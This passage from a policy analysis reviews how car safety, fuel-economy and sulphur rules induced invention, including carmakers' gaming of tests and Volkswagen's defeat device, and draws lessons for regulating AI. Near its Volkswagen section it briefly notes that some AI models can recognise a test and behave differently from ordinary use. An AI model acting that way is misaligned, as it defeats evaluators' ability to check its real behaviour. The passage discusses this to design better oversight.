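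### The airbag rule

In 1970 only about 25 to 30 percent of American motorists wore seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the Transportation Department's new road-safety agency, decided to require protection that worked without any action by the driver or passengers. To pass the rule's crash test, a car had to hit a barrier at speeds up to 30 miles an hour without causing certain injuries to a dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall. The deadline was July 1973 for the front seats and July 1974 for the others. The rule did not name a device, but Transportation Secretary John Volpe had made clear in 1969 that he expected airbags.

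Ford asked for an easier alternative, the ignition interlock, which stops a car from starting until the people in front have buckled up. NHTSA accepted it in October 1971. Carmakers also lobbied the Nixon White House. *The Case for Some Regulation*, a later article on the dispute, reports that the lobbying worked and that Volpe delayed the original requirement by two years.

Interlocks appeared on 1974 models, and drivers hated them. Many disconnected the wires, and the House of Representatives soon voted by a large margin to end the requirement. *Automaker Response to Passive Restraint Regulation* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) treats the interlock as a costly detour. It added no protection beyond that of the belts already in the car, and it depended on the cooperation of people who did not want to wear them.

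General Motors had meanwhile developed a working airbag. It fitted 1,000 Chevrolets with airbags for a trial in 1973, ordered 100,000 sensor systems from the supplier Eaton, and offered the airbag as an option on some large cars from the 1974 to 1976 model years. It had hoped to sell at least 300,000 but sold just over 10,000. It then dropped the airbag and joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule.

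It is hard to tell how much of this failure was due to weak demand. The option cost $225 to $315, but John DeLorean, a former General Motors executive, said the company would have charged about $100 under its usual pricing method. Abeles and colleagues add that General Motors did little to market the airbag and gave up quickly. But airbag cars were exempt from the hated interlock, which should have helped sales.

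The price also depended on how many cars had airbags. A 1988 study for NHTSA estimated that a driver's airbag for the Ford Tempo would cost the buyer $1,233 if Ford made 25,000 a year, but $390 if it made 350,000 (both in 2002 prices). Airbags were therefore expensive partly because nobody had to install them, and carmakers could then argue that they were too expensive to require. The effect of volume on price may explain much of the gap between forecasts in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the industry's averaged $1,032 and those of NHTSA, insurers and others averaged $474.

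### Courts, and the return of the airbag

In 1972 a federal appeals court confirmed that NHTSA could require technology that did not yet exist. But the deadlines kept moving, and in 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled the rule. Two years later the Supreme Court observed that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag and lost. It found the cancellation "arbitrary and capricious", partly because the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags.

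In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole brought the rule back with a new timetable. Ten percent of a company's cars had to have automatic protection in the 1987 model year, 25 percent in 1988, 40 percent in 1989 and all in 1990. Carmakers could use airbags or automatic seat belts, which wrapped around the occupant when the door closed. A car with an airbag counted as one and a half cars towards the quota. Dole did not want to require airbags alone, because she feared a public backlash and thought such a requirement might stifle other inventions. She also offered to drop the rule if states with two-thirds of the population made seat belts compulsory by April 1989, but the states did not reach that threshold.

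Buyers disliked automatic belts almost as much as they had disliked the interlock. In 1988 Chrysler became the first American carmaker to make airbags standard in all its domestic cars. The three big Detroit companies sold just over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. A third of American companies' 1990 models had airbags, compared with 6 percent of Japanese companies' models, which mostly had automatic belts. In 1991 Congress made airbags compulsory in all cars from the 1998 model year and in light trucks from the 1999 model year. NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 12,776 lives by August 2003.

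The airbag rule fits poorly with the narrow version of the Porter hypothesis, which favours flexible rules. It set a performance standard, which let carmakers choose cheaper devices that turned out to be worse. Abeles and colleagues believe that an airbags-only rule from the start would have brought costs down faster, because suppliers could have focused on one product and made more of it. But they have the benefit of hindsight. A regulator in 1970 could not be sure that airbags were reliable, and early designs later killed some children and small women in minor crashes.

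The rule's measure of success was a bigger problem than the freedom it gave carmakers. An automatic belt might protect a dummy well enough in a test, but drivers could detach some types, and others had a lap belt that people had to fasten themselves. The exhaust standards had no such gap between testing and everyday use at first, because a converter cleans the exhaust whether or not the driver cares about pollution.

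### Patents in the two fields

Lee and colleagues counted American patents to find out how much invention the two rules had produced. They searched patent summaries for combinations of seven words related to exhaust, such as "catalysts" and "emission", and 15 related to safety, such as "airbag" and "brake". They also searched the patent office's categories, then read the summaries to remove irrelevant patents. This left 2,108 patents on emission control and 6,357 on safety. They dated each patent by its application, since approval can take years. They describe the period as 1968 to 1998, though their safety results run from 1965 to 2000.

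Patent applications in both fields rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose again in the 1990s. American firms filed about 63 percent of the safety patents but only 41 percent of those on emission control. Foreign carmakers also had to meet the exhaust limits to sell cars in the United States.

To separate the effect of regulation from general trends, Lee and colleagues used a statistical model that can be written like this:

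log(expected patents) = a + b × log(compliance cost the year before) + c × all car patents + an adjustment for the year

Here b is roughly the percentage by which patents rise when compliance cost rises by 1 percent. It was 0.36 for safety as a whole and 0.91 for airbags. The estimates for seat belts (0.39) and emission control (−0.09) were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Lee and colleagues argue that the exhaust rule led to invention, although these results, taken literally, would mean that only the airbag rule did. They point out that their estimate for emission control is an average over three decades, including the 1980s, when the limits hardly changed. They rely instead on the yearly adjustments, which were high in the 1970s and 1990s, when carmakers faced new limits.

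Neither set of numbers is very reliable. The data contain one total per year for each field, and the model has a separate adjustment for almost every year, which leaves only a few years to determine the effect of cost. The adjustments include everything else that changed, such as fuel prices and cheaper electronics. Spending on airbags also rose when carmakers installed more of them, whether because of regulators or customers, so it is a poor measure of how strict the rule was.

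*Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007), a companion study of only exhaust patents, improves on this by grouping the years into seven periods and following 15 companies separately. Patents rose with compliance costs in 1970–73 and 1990–93, around the two toughest laws, among both carmakers and suppliers. But the study assumes that device costs stayed constant from 1970 to 1972, so the result for the first period shows little more than that patenting was high after the law passed. The timing still supports the weak version of the hypothesis, because the increases came when Congress tightened the limits and faded when it stopped.

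In *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, the published version, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011) found that American firms also temporarily became more inventive than foreign rivals in the American market. The 2007 version presents this lead as support for Porter's idea of innovation offsets. That uses the term too loosely, because a lead in patents does not show that any firm recovered the cost of complying. The 2007 version also includes the caveat that the firms may have funded this work with money taken from other research.

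The most useful finding is that patenting in the two fields followed such similar patterns in the early 1970s that anyone who had only the patent counts would have expected airbags to spread along with converters. Airbag patents were unusually common in 1971–73, when the rule still had a nearby deadline, and unusually rare from 1974. Patents can show that companies are looking for a way to meet a rule, but not whether the public will get the technology or whether the companies want to use it. Seat-belt patents were also above their usual level for most of the 1970s, and the industry preferred better belts to airbags.

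### Why only one rule worked on time

The best-known explanation is that the agencies differed in their power to grant delays. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that the outcomes differed because of politics and how the agencies carried out the rules, rather than the cost or complexity of the devices. In Lee and colleagues' summary, NHTSA could move its own deadlines, while the EPA needed an act of Congress, so carmakers knew which agency they could pressure. Abeles and colleagues quote an account in which William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, told carmakers that the law left him little room, and they then concentrated on defeating the airbag.

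This explanation fits most of the facts, but it overstates how firm the exhaust deadlines were. The EPA could extend them by one year on its own, and Congress later granted several more. Carmakers' obligations during the delays may have mattered more. The interim exhaust limits were strict enough to put converters into most new cars by 1975. When NHTSA postponed the airbag rule, it required only the interlock, so carmakers had no reason to mass-produce airbags. After one delay, they could also reasonably hope for another.

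Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a black box. Introducing a device is different from perfecting it, especially when carmakers and suppliers have to develop it together. An airbag must inflate within milliseconds, possibly after sitting unused for ten years, and can injure people if it goes off at the wrong time. But the converter was also difficult, since it needed a new fuel nationwide, a supply of platinum and, later, a computer in every car. General Motors was selling airbags before any carmaker had to install a converter.

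Technical difficulty helps explain why some exhaust limits took longer than others. Oxidation catalysts were ready for 1975, but the nitrogen oxide limit, which needed a more complicated device, came later and in a weaker form. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, in earlier work with the engineer Edward Rubin, suggested that the industry may have had three-way catalysts by the mid-1970s but that it did not believe it could perfect them in time. If so, even a firm deadline could not have made the industry meet all the limits at once.

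Both technologies had capable suppliers, but only catalyst makers could count on sales. A catalyst maker that invested in a factory in 1973 could expect nearly every carmaker to need its product within two years. Eaton had an order for 100,000 airbag sensor systems from one customer, which then sold only about a tenth that many cars with airbags. A firm deadline therefore made carmakers buy the technology and made suppliers willing to invest in it.

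Demand cannot explain why converters spread in the 1970s and airbags did not. An airbag protects the person who pays for it, while most of the benefit of a converter goes to strangers, so airbags had more appeal to buyers. Demand mattered much more once the airbag rule was weak. In the early 1980s fewer than one car buyer in ten ranked safety first, but by the late 1990s about a third did. John Graham, who interviewed people in the industry, concluded that the market rather than regulation had brought airbags back. Abeles and colleagues think regulation and demand reinforced each other, which seems more likely. Because of the rule, buyers after 1984 were increasingly choosing between an airbag and an automatic belt, rather than between an airbag and nothing.

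### Which of these conditions hold for AI developers

Lawmakers could copy the firm deadline for AI by fixing a date in law and limiting a regulator's power to move it. They would also have to require a result that someone could check, which is much harder. Congress could limit carbon monoxide to 3.4 grams per mile because a laboratory could measure it, but AI safety has no such single number. Even the exhaust test eventually failed in some cases, because carmakers wrote software that detected when a car was being tested.

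Developers already have ways to reduce some AI risks. They can filter dangerous requests and protect a model's weights from theft, and a strict rule could push them to do both better, just as the exhaust limits pushed industry to improve a crude existing catalyst. But no developer can yet reliably prove that a highly capable model will behave well when nobody is checking. A deadline for proving this might end like the original nitrogen oxide limit, which the industry missed and Congress relaxed.

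Outside suppliers could play a smaller part in AI safety than they did with cars. A catalytic converter fits into the exhaust pipe and needs only modest changes to the engine. Some AI safeguards are similar, such as filters and software that monitors what a model does. Specialist firms could compete to sell these if a rule guaranteed customers. But changing how a model learns, or studying its inner workings, requires access that a frontier developer controls. Unless a rule also gave outside researchers that access, it might produce many new add-on safeguards and far fewer improvements to the models themselves.

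Customers want some AI safeguards for their own protection, much as a driver wants to survive a crash. Safeguards against misuse by strangers, like clean exhaust, mainly benefit other people, so developers will probably supply too few of them unless they have to.

The exhaust rule also covered every new car sold in the country, so a company could not avoid it by building cars abroad. The government of a large market could set the same condition for AI services, but it would be much harder to enforce for models whose weights anyone can download and run.

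Carmakers and AI developers also change their products at different speeds. Ford needed 44 to 60 months to make a major design change in the 1970s, so a five-year deadline was demanding. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, and a limit set five years ahead could be irrelevant by the time it took effect. Shorter deadlines with interim limits would suit them better, provided that each limit required a real improvement. If a regulator instead accepted a written safety plan whenever developers missed a deadline, it would repeat the decision to let carmakers install seat-belt interlocks instead of airbags.

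## Fuel-economy and carbon standards for cars

Unlike the exhaust limits of 1970, which applied to every new car, fuel-economy standards apply to the average of all the new cars a company sells. The United States introduced them later that decade, and Japan, the European Union and several other countries have since passed similar rules. Some set a minimum in miles per gallon and others a maximum in grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, but the two are nearly equivalent because a litre of petrol always releases the same amount of carbon dioxide when it burns. No equivalent of the catalytic converter can remove the gas from a car's exhaust, so a carmaker can comply honestly only by selling cars that burn less fuel.

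A carmaker can meet a fuel-economy or carbon standard without inventing anything, and it can appear to meet one without saving any fuel. Economists have measured several of carmakers' responses separately, so car standards are a good case for studying how much of the response to a rule is invention.

### How a fleet average works

Suppose a carmaker sells 60 large cars, which emit 170 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, for every 40 small ones, which emit 120. The average is 150. The government announces a limit of 140, to take effect in five years.

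| What the company does | Average in the test | Average on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 150 |
| Changes its prices until it sells 40 large cars and 60 small ones | 140 | 140 |
| Makes every car about 11 percent lighter and less powerful | 140 | 140 |
| Fits every car with existing technology that saves 7 percent | 140 | 140 |
| Sells six electric cars in place of six large ones | 140 | 140 |
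| Prepares its cars for the test so that every result falls by 7 percent | 140 | 150 |

The third row uses estimates from *Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel 2009), a study of American cars. Cutting a car's weight by 10 percent raises its fuel economy by a little over 4 percent, and cutting its horsepower by 10 percent raises it by 2.6 percent. Only the electric cars might require an invention, and only if nobody has developed a suitable electric car yet.

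The company could also lobby for a limit of 150, or pay the fine, as Mercedes and a few others did for years in the United States. American rules let it buy credits from a rival that has beaten its own target, and EU rules let companies pool their fleets. For some years the EU also counted each very clean car as more than one. If each electric car counts as two, the hypothetical company can meet the limit by selling just four of them, although its true average falls only to about 143.

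A fleet average is therefore a very flexible performance standard. Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025) point out in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* that a company is unlikely to pay for research into more distant technology while an easier option meets the standard.

### Better engines under a standard that stood still

The American standard for passenger cars rose from 18 miles per gallon in 1978 to 27.5 in 1990 and then stayed there for two decades. Engineers kept improving engines and transmissions, replacing carburettors with fuel injection and adding valves and gears. But the average fuel economy of new cars rose by less than 6.5 percent between 1980 and 2004, while their horsepower rose 80 percent and weight 12 percent. The Honda Accord, for example, became more than 50 percent heavier and nearly three times as powerful.

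*Automobiles on steroids* (Knittel, 2011), the published version of the study, estimates that the same progress could have raised fuel economy by nearly 60 percent by 2006 if weight, horsepower and torque (an engine's turning force) had stayed at their 1980 levels. Fuel economy actually rose by 15 percent, according to the draft.

Buyers had little reason to want better fuel economy, since the real price of petrol fell by 30 percent between 1980 and 2004. The rule also set a laxer standard for light trucks, including sport utility vehicles, than for cars, and light trucks' share of sales grew from about 20 percent to 51 percent. Knittel found that progress was fastest in the early 1980s, when the standard was rising quickly and petrol was expensive, though that timing can't show which of the two mattered more.

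So under a weak standard, an industry can keep inventing but use almost all of the improvement for something other than reducing the regulated harm. Jaffe and Palmer measured total research spending, which would not show this.

### Faster adoption when the standards tightened

The United States raised its fuel-economy standards for light trucks in 2003, then raised standards for both light trucks and cars between 2007 and 2009. In those same years, the EU replaced a voluntary carbon target with a mandatory one. Klier and Linn (2016), in *The effect of vehicle fuel economy standards on technology adoption*, found that carmakers responded by adopting fuel-saving technology faster and giving up some engine power.

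To separate these two responses, they estimated the least fuel that a vehicle of a given weight and power could use, and how that minimum changed from year to year. A fall in the minimum means that the carmaker has adopted better technology, because fitting a weaker engine would leave the minimum unchanged. They then compared companies whose fleets were far from the new limit with companies already close to it, because high petrol prices and the 2008 recession affected both groups.

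In the working-paper version, *The Effect of Vehicle Fuel Economy Standards on Technology Adoption*, Klier and Linn (2014) report that technology in American light trucks was improving enough to save about 1.5 percent of fuel a year. A company one standard deviation further than average from meeting its limit improved its trucks twice as fast in 2007–09. The same gap added 0.5 percentage points a year to the rate of improvement for American cars in 2010–12 and 0.3 points for European cars. Carmakers began to respond when a government adopted a standard, usually two or three years before it took effect, because they redesign an engine only once every seven to ten years.

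Klier and Linn also estimated that if a standard cut the fuel use of American light trucks by 10 percent, buyers would value the lost power about as much as the fuel they saved. The loss was smaller for cars but still substantial. An estimate of innovation offsets that counted only the fuel savings would therefore be too high.

### Did the standards lead to invention?

Rozendaal and Vollebergh studied invention rather than adoption. They collected patents on car technology from 2000 to 2016, held by 3,646 companies, universities and individuals. To leave out trivial inventions, they counted only those whose owners had sought protection in Europe, the United States and Japan, which left 34,622. They classed 16,627 as clean (electric, hydrogen or hybrid technology) and 19,392 as dirty (combustion-engine technology), with some in both groups. Most of the patent holders were suppliers or research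 firms, such as Bosch, rather than carmakers.

Their main contribution is a measure of stringency:

stringency = (average emissions of new cars now − the limit) ÷ (years until the limit takes effect)

They set stringency to zero unless the limit is binding, meaning that it is mandatory and the average new car does not yet meet it. In 2009, for example, the EU's new cars averaged 145.7 grams per kilometre, and the EU adopted a limit of 130 for 2015. Carmakers had to cut 15.7 grams in six years, so the stringency was 2.62 grams a year. For the invented company above, which has to cut 10 grams in five years, it is 2. If the company does nothing for three years, it must cut the same 10 grams in two years, and the stringency rises to 5.

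Inventors sell in many countries, so Rozendaal and Vollebergh measured each inventor's exposure to regulation as a weighted average of European, American and Japanese stringency. The weights depended on where the inventor had filed patents before 2000, so a supplier that had filed mostly in Japan counted as mainly exposed to Japanese rules. They also controlled for fuel taxes, fuel prices, research subsidies, each inventor's earlier patents and trends common to all inventors.

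A 10 percent increase in the stringency measure led to almost 2 percent more clean patents the following year, and a 10 percent increase in fuel tax led to almost 3 percent more. The measure in the model is one plus the stringency, so for the EU in 2009 a 10 percent increase would have meant cutting about 0.36 grams more each year.

Governments can change standards by much larger amounts than fuel taxes, so standards may have the larger effect despite these two percentages. Rozendaal and Vollebergh calculate that if every country in their data had decided in 2017 to require zero emissions from new cars by 2035, clean patents would have risen by almost 20 percent. Fuel taxes would have had to rise by 67 percent to achieve the same increase. The estimate for fuel taxes was less reliable, since it changed a good deal with the statistical method.

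The effect of the standards differed greatly between technologies.

| Kind of invention | Change in patents when the stringency measure rises by 10 percent | Statistically distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | +3.0% | Yes |
| Hydrogen vehicles and fuel cells | +2.2% | Yes |
| Hybrid vehicles | +1.3% | No |
| More efficient combustion engines | +1.2% | Weakly |
| Other combustion-engine technology | +0.5% | No |

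The whole result came from electric and hydrogen technology. Rozendaal and Vollebergh found no evidence that inventors moved resources out of combustion engines, although they had expected that this might happen. Their estimate for all combustion-engine patents together was slightly positive but indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that carmakers still expected to sell combustion engines for a long time, and that more efficient engines also helped them meet the standards.

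They estimate that without any standards, inventors would have filed 2,041 fewer clean patents between 2001 and 2016, about one-eighth of the total. Japanese standards accounted for about half of the 2,041, and European and American standards for about a quarter each.

The evidence is weaker than that from the European carbon market, where Calel and Dechezleprêtre could compare similar firms on either side of a threshold. All the variation in stringency here comes from the rules of only three markets. Almost half of the patent holders had no patents before 2000, so Rozendaal and Vollebergh gave them the average exposure, and the result depends on differences among the rest. Governments might also have set strict limits because they expected electric cars to improve anyway, which would make the effect look too large. Rozendaal and Vollebergh think this unlikely, because electric cars were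 rare and very expensive when the EU and the United States tightened their rules, and nothing in the announcements suggests that officials expected a breakthrough. Rozendaal and Vollebergh could not measure lobbying and gaming, which would have made the effect look too small.

Carmakers could have met all of these limits with combustion engines, so none was a technology-forcing standard. Japan based its targets on the best car already on sale. If the estimates are right, a limit can induce invention even when one existing product already meets it, as long as the average product doesn't. Averaging emissions across a company's fleet helps explain why some of that invention was so ambitious. An electric car counts as zero emissions, so each one sold helps offset the emissions of the large cars the company would rather keep selling.

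### Why earlier studies found nothing

Two 2010 studies, one by Crabb and Johnson and one by Vollebergh, had found that fuel-economy standards had no effect on green patents. Rozendaal and Vollebergh give two reasons.

First, there was little effect for those studies to find, because for most of the years they covered, their data came largely from standards that did not force carmakers to improve their cars. Until about 2010, the average new American car already met its standard. The EU had only voluntary targets until 2009, and just two manufacturers met the ones for 2008.

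Second, the studies measured each standard by its current or past level. By that measure, the American car standard was just as strict in 2005 as in 1990, although better engines had made it far easier to meet. The measure also leaves out limits that have been adopted but are not yet in force. The EU's limit for 2015 would not have counted until that year, six years after its adoption gave inventors a reason to start work.

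### Fuel prices and the pull of past research

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied how 3,412 patent holders responded to fuel prices between 1986 and 2005. Oil prices are much the same everywhere, but fuel taxes differ, so the price changes each patent holder faced depended on where its customers were. When the fuel price rose by 10 percent, clean patents rose by about 10 percent and combustion-engine patents fell by about 6 percent.

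Unlike the standards, higher fuel prices reduce combustion-engine patents, and this is the main contrast between them. Expensive fuel makes every petrol car less attractive, so an inventor can expect to earn less from improving one. A fleet-average standard lets a company sell as many petrol cars as it likes, provided that the fleet as a whole passes. A fuel tax may not have the same effect as a price rise from other causes. When Aghion and colleagues looked at fuel taxes alone, combustion-engine patents still fell, but by less. Rozendaal and Vollebergh found a clear fall only in response to the non-tax part of the price.

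Aghion and colleagues also tested whether emission rules had an effect and found none. But their index covered limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides rather than on fuel use, so their result is only weak evidence about fuel-economy standards.

They also found path dependence, meaning that inventors tend to continue with what they have done before. An inventor with 10 percent more past clean patents produced about 3 percent more new ones, and the figure for combustion engines was almost 6 percent. An inventor's clean patents also rose by 2.7 percent when other firms in the countries where its researchers worked had 10 percent more clean patents, and fell by 1.7 percent when those firms had 10 percent more combustion-engine patents. Early rules may therefore matter more than late ones. If a rule leads a firm to start clean research, the firm may continue after the rule weakens, but an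 industry with a century of experience in combustion engines will tend to keep improving them.

### Heavier cars and taped-up doors

Many countries adjust a carmaker's target to the size or weight of its cars, so that makers of large cars can meet it. Weight-based targets give companies a reason to build heavier cars. In Japan the target fell in steps as weight rose, so a car just below a step could qualify for an easier target by gaining a few kilograms. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that carmakers took advantage of this, with far more models than chance would explain right at the weights where the target became easier. According to a summary in *Working Papers*, a series from the research group E2e, the rule made 10 percent of Japanese vehicles heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. The carmakers broke no rule, but heavier cars burn more fuel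 and are more dangerous to other people in a crash.

European carmakers concentrated on doing well in the laboratory test on which the EU based its carbon limit. Reynaert and Sallee (2021) studied the test ratings in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* The working-paper version (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) explains that carmakers paid private test centres to run each car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds. The rules did not expressly forbid modifying the car first, and companies removed optional equipment and side mirrors, taped over the gaps between body panels and overinflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to do well at exactly the speeds in the test.

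Reynaert and Sallee measured the gap between laboratory and on-road fuel consumption using records from a Dutch company whose cards drivers use to pay for fuel. Drivers also enter their mileage at the pump, so they could calculate the actual fuel consumption of some 266,000 drivers over 24 million visits. Consumption on the road was about 12 percent higher than in the laboratory for the oldest models in the data, and almost 55 percent higher for models released in 2014.

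| | 2006 models | 2014 models |
|---|---|---|
| Official consumption, litres per 100 km | 6.2 | just under 4 |

On the road, consumption fell only from 6.5 litres for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 percent of the official improvement since the policy began was false. Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. But that would not explain why the gap between official and on-road consumption grew so sharply after the EU proposed its limit in 2007 and made it law in 2009, or why it grew for each of the ten biggest brands in the data. The EU had already used the test for about a decade for consumer labels and for limits on other pollutants, but the test became much less accurate once carbon rules depended on it.

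Car buyers may even have gained from carmakers gaming the tests. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, gaming saves carmakers the cost of complying, and they pass much of the saving on in lower prices. Buyers gain more from the lower prices than they lose by choosing cars based on false information, but people harmed by climate change are worse off. If the simulations are right, a regulator can't rely on customers to expose a false test result.

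Carmakers also gamed the tests and invented cleaner technology at the same time. Clean patenting rose in response to the EU's limit in the years it came into force, so false test scores do not prove that a rule produced no invention. They do mean that carmakers needed less real improvement than the rule appeared to require.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen went beyond preparing cars for emissions tests and cheated on them. Diesel engines use less fuel than petrol engines, so selling more of them helps a company meet a carbon limit, but they have more trouble meeting limits on nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars, known as a defeat device, that recognised the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened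 them on the road.

Outsiders discovered Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired West Virginia University engineers to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. Their 2014 report showed that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another up to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within the limit. California's regulator investigated, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat.

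The cars passed the official laboratory test, so that test could not have exposed the software. The engineers exposed it by measuring the same pollutant in conditions the software did not recognise. The EU later added a road test for nitrogen oxides. Some AI models can also recognise a test, so regulators who test them would need a similar check on how a model behaves in ordinary use.

### The American reversals of 2025 and 2026

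The United States has since removed most of the pressure on its carmakers. In 2025 Congress reduced the fine for missing the fuel-economy standard to zero and revoked California's permission to require zero-emission cars. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles.

It is too early to measure the effect on invention using patents. Rozendaal and Vollebergh used a database from October 2020 but had to end their analysis at 2016 because later records were incomplete. With a similar lag, good figures for 2026 may not exist until about 2030. Carmakers' investment plans are available sooner but are less reliable as a guide. In December 2025 Ford announced charges of $19.5 billion, mostly for cutting back its electric-car business. But a federal tax credit for buyers of electric cars had ended in September, which would have hurt sales regardless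 of the standards, and a carmaker can cancel a model without cancelling research.

The earlier estimates suggest the loss may be small. American standards accounted for about a quarter of the 2,041 extra clean patents, or roughly 3 percent of all clean patents in the period. Inventors who sell worldwide must still consider other countries' rules, and path dependence should keep some of them working on electric cars. The loss could be larger than 3 percent, though, because the limits the agency repealed were stricter than those in force for most of the study period.

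The removal of the fine also exposes a weakness in Rozendaal and Vollebergh's formula, which counts a mandatory limit as binding whether or not the government punishes anyone for missing it. They suggest adding fines to the measure in future work.

### Two predictions for AI

A fleet average would be a poor way to regulate AI safety. A clean car can make up for a dirty one because carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever car emits it, but a developer's safe AI models wouldn't undo the harm from one that helps someone build a weapon. A safety limit would have to apply to each model, as the exhaust limits applied to each car.

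The first prediction is that a safety rule will induce invention only if it is binding. Suppose a government requires that a developer's filters miss no more than 5 percent of dangerous requests. If the average developer already misses only 3 percent, the rule's stringency is zero, however much developers spend on documenting their compliance. If the limit is 1 percent in two years, the average developer has to improve by one percentage point a year. The limit can be one that some developers already meet. A government that doesn't know what is technically possible could copy Japan and make the best developer's present result the future minimum standard for all. The leader would then have little to do, but its rivals would have to catch up. All this depends on a test that developers can't easily game and a penalty larger than the cost of complying.

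The second prediction is that a rule can lead to safer technology without slowing work on the riskier kind. Car standards led to more electric and hydrogen inventions, but combustion-engine research continued. An AI safety rule might likewise lead to better safeguards while developers kept building more capable models just as fast. A government that also wanted to slow that work would probably have to make it less profitable, as higher fuel prices did for combustion-engine research, or restrict it directly.

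AI might differ from cars in two ways that would have opposite effects. First, an electric car replaces a petrol car, but a safeguard usually becomes part of the model whose risks it reduces. A safeguard may therefore make a powerful model easier to sell and encourage developers to build more of them. Second, safety and capability research compete for the same experts and computer chips. If those are scarce enough, a strict rule could draw them away from capability research, whereas the car standards apparently did not draw resources away from research on combustion engines.

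## Sulphur rules for US power plants

American rules on sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants changed form twice between 1971 and 1990, whereas fuel-economy rules have mostly changed in strictness. The pollutant and the main technology for removing it stayed the same, so researchers can compare what engineers invented when the government limited emissions, when it in effect required a particular machine, and when it let companies trade permits to pollute.

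### How a scrubber works

Coal contains sulphur, which turns into sulphur dioxide when the coal burns. Sulphur dioxide irritates the lungs, and in the atmosphere it forms acid rain and fine particles. A scrubber removes it from the flue gas before the flue gas reaches the chimney. The most common type, the wet scrubber, sprays the flue gas with water and ground limestone. The acidic sulphur dioxide reacts with the alkaline limestone to form a solid, which the company can dump or turn into gypsum for wallboard. A modern wet scrubber removes at least 95 percent of the sulphur dioxide. A dry scrubber, which sprays lime that dries to a powder, is cheaper but removes only 80 to 90 percent.

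Power stations in London had scrubbers as early as 1926. But Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) report in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* that only three commercial scrubbers were running at American power plants in 1971. Companies had mostly built tall chimneys to spread the sulphur dioxide over a wider area, or bought lower-sulphur coal.

### Three kinds of rule

The 1971 rule was a performance standard that limited new plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat from their fuel. Companies could meet it by buying cleaner coal, washing the coal before burning it or installing a scrubber. Depending on the coal, they had to remove between zero and 85 percent of the sulphur.

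The 1979 rule kept that limit but also required new plants to remove 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide, or 70 percent if their emissions were low enough. Washing coal removes less than 30 percent of the sulphur, so every new plant needed a scrubber, even if it burned clean coal. The rule therefore worked much like a design standard, although it specified a percentage rather than a device. Congress had wanted scrubbers at every new plant partly to protect the jobs of miners in states with high-sulphur coal. The rule also exempted existing plants, and companies responded by keeping them running longer.

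In 1990 Congress instead capped the industry's total emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. The government gave companies permits, each allowing one ton of emissions. Companies could trade them, as in Europe's later carbon market, or save them for future years. Trading began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest generating units and covered nearly all the others from 2000.

### Invention and practice before 1990

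To count inventions, Taylor and colleagues asked the field's patent examiner how he searched for earlier work, and used his categories to find 2,681 American patents. Inventors filed no more than four a year before 1970, although the government had paid for research since 1955. After Congress ordered national air-quality standards in 1970, inventors filed at least 76 a year. The number of American companies selling scrubbers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

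Inventors also responded to laws they only expected. Patenting peaked in 1988, a year after the Senate tried and failed to pass a stricter law. Experts told Taylor and colleagues that the prospect of that law caused the peak, because many people expected it to require cheap scrubbers on old plants. The 1990 law removed most of the market for these scrubbers by giving companies cheaper ways to comply.

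Taylor and colleagues conclude that regulation did more for invention than public research spending. In their statistical model, the timing of laws and expected laws accounted for 39 percent of the variation in patents, and public research spending for 4 percent. The comparison is somewhat biased towards regulation, because the researchers chose which years to count as responses to a law. Patents also understate the value of public research. The researchers themselves describe a government-funded test site in Kentucky as key to the scrubbers that plants use today. But the jump in patenting after 1970 is too large for either problem to explain.

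The 1979 rule changed the direction of research. Patents on cleaning coal before burning it had grown quickly in the early 1970s, then fell steeply once cleaning alone could no longer meet the standard for new plants. Inventors turned to dry scrubbers. Overall patenting peaked around the time of this rule, so a rule that leaves firms little choice can still induce much invention, though mostly in the technology it favours.

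Much of the improvement came from using scrubbers rather than from designing them. Early scrubbers corroded and clogged, and workers sometimes had to clear the blockages with jackhammers or dynamite. Companies gradually learned the chemistry and hired or trained specialists to run the machines. Using records from 88 plants, Taylor and colleagues found that the cost of running wet scrubbers fell to 83 percent of its earlier level each time the total electricity generated with them doubled. The price of a new scrubber for a standard plant also halved over about twenty years. Most of these gains came before 1990, and they depended on a rule that made companies install scrubbers while the technology was still unreliable.

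### Cheaper scrubbers, then cleaner ones

Economists generally expected permit trading to produce more invention than the older rules. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) found that patenting was lower after 1990, but that the inventions served a different purpose. Popp compared 180 scrubbers, grouped by the rule that applied when they came into service. The last row covers scrubbers installed in the 1990s at plants outside the two earlier rules.

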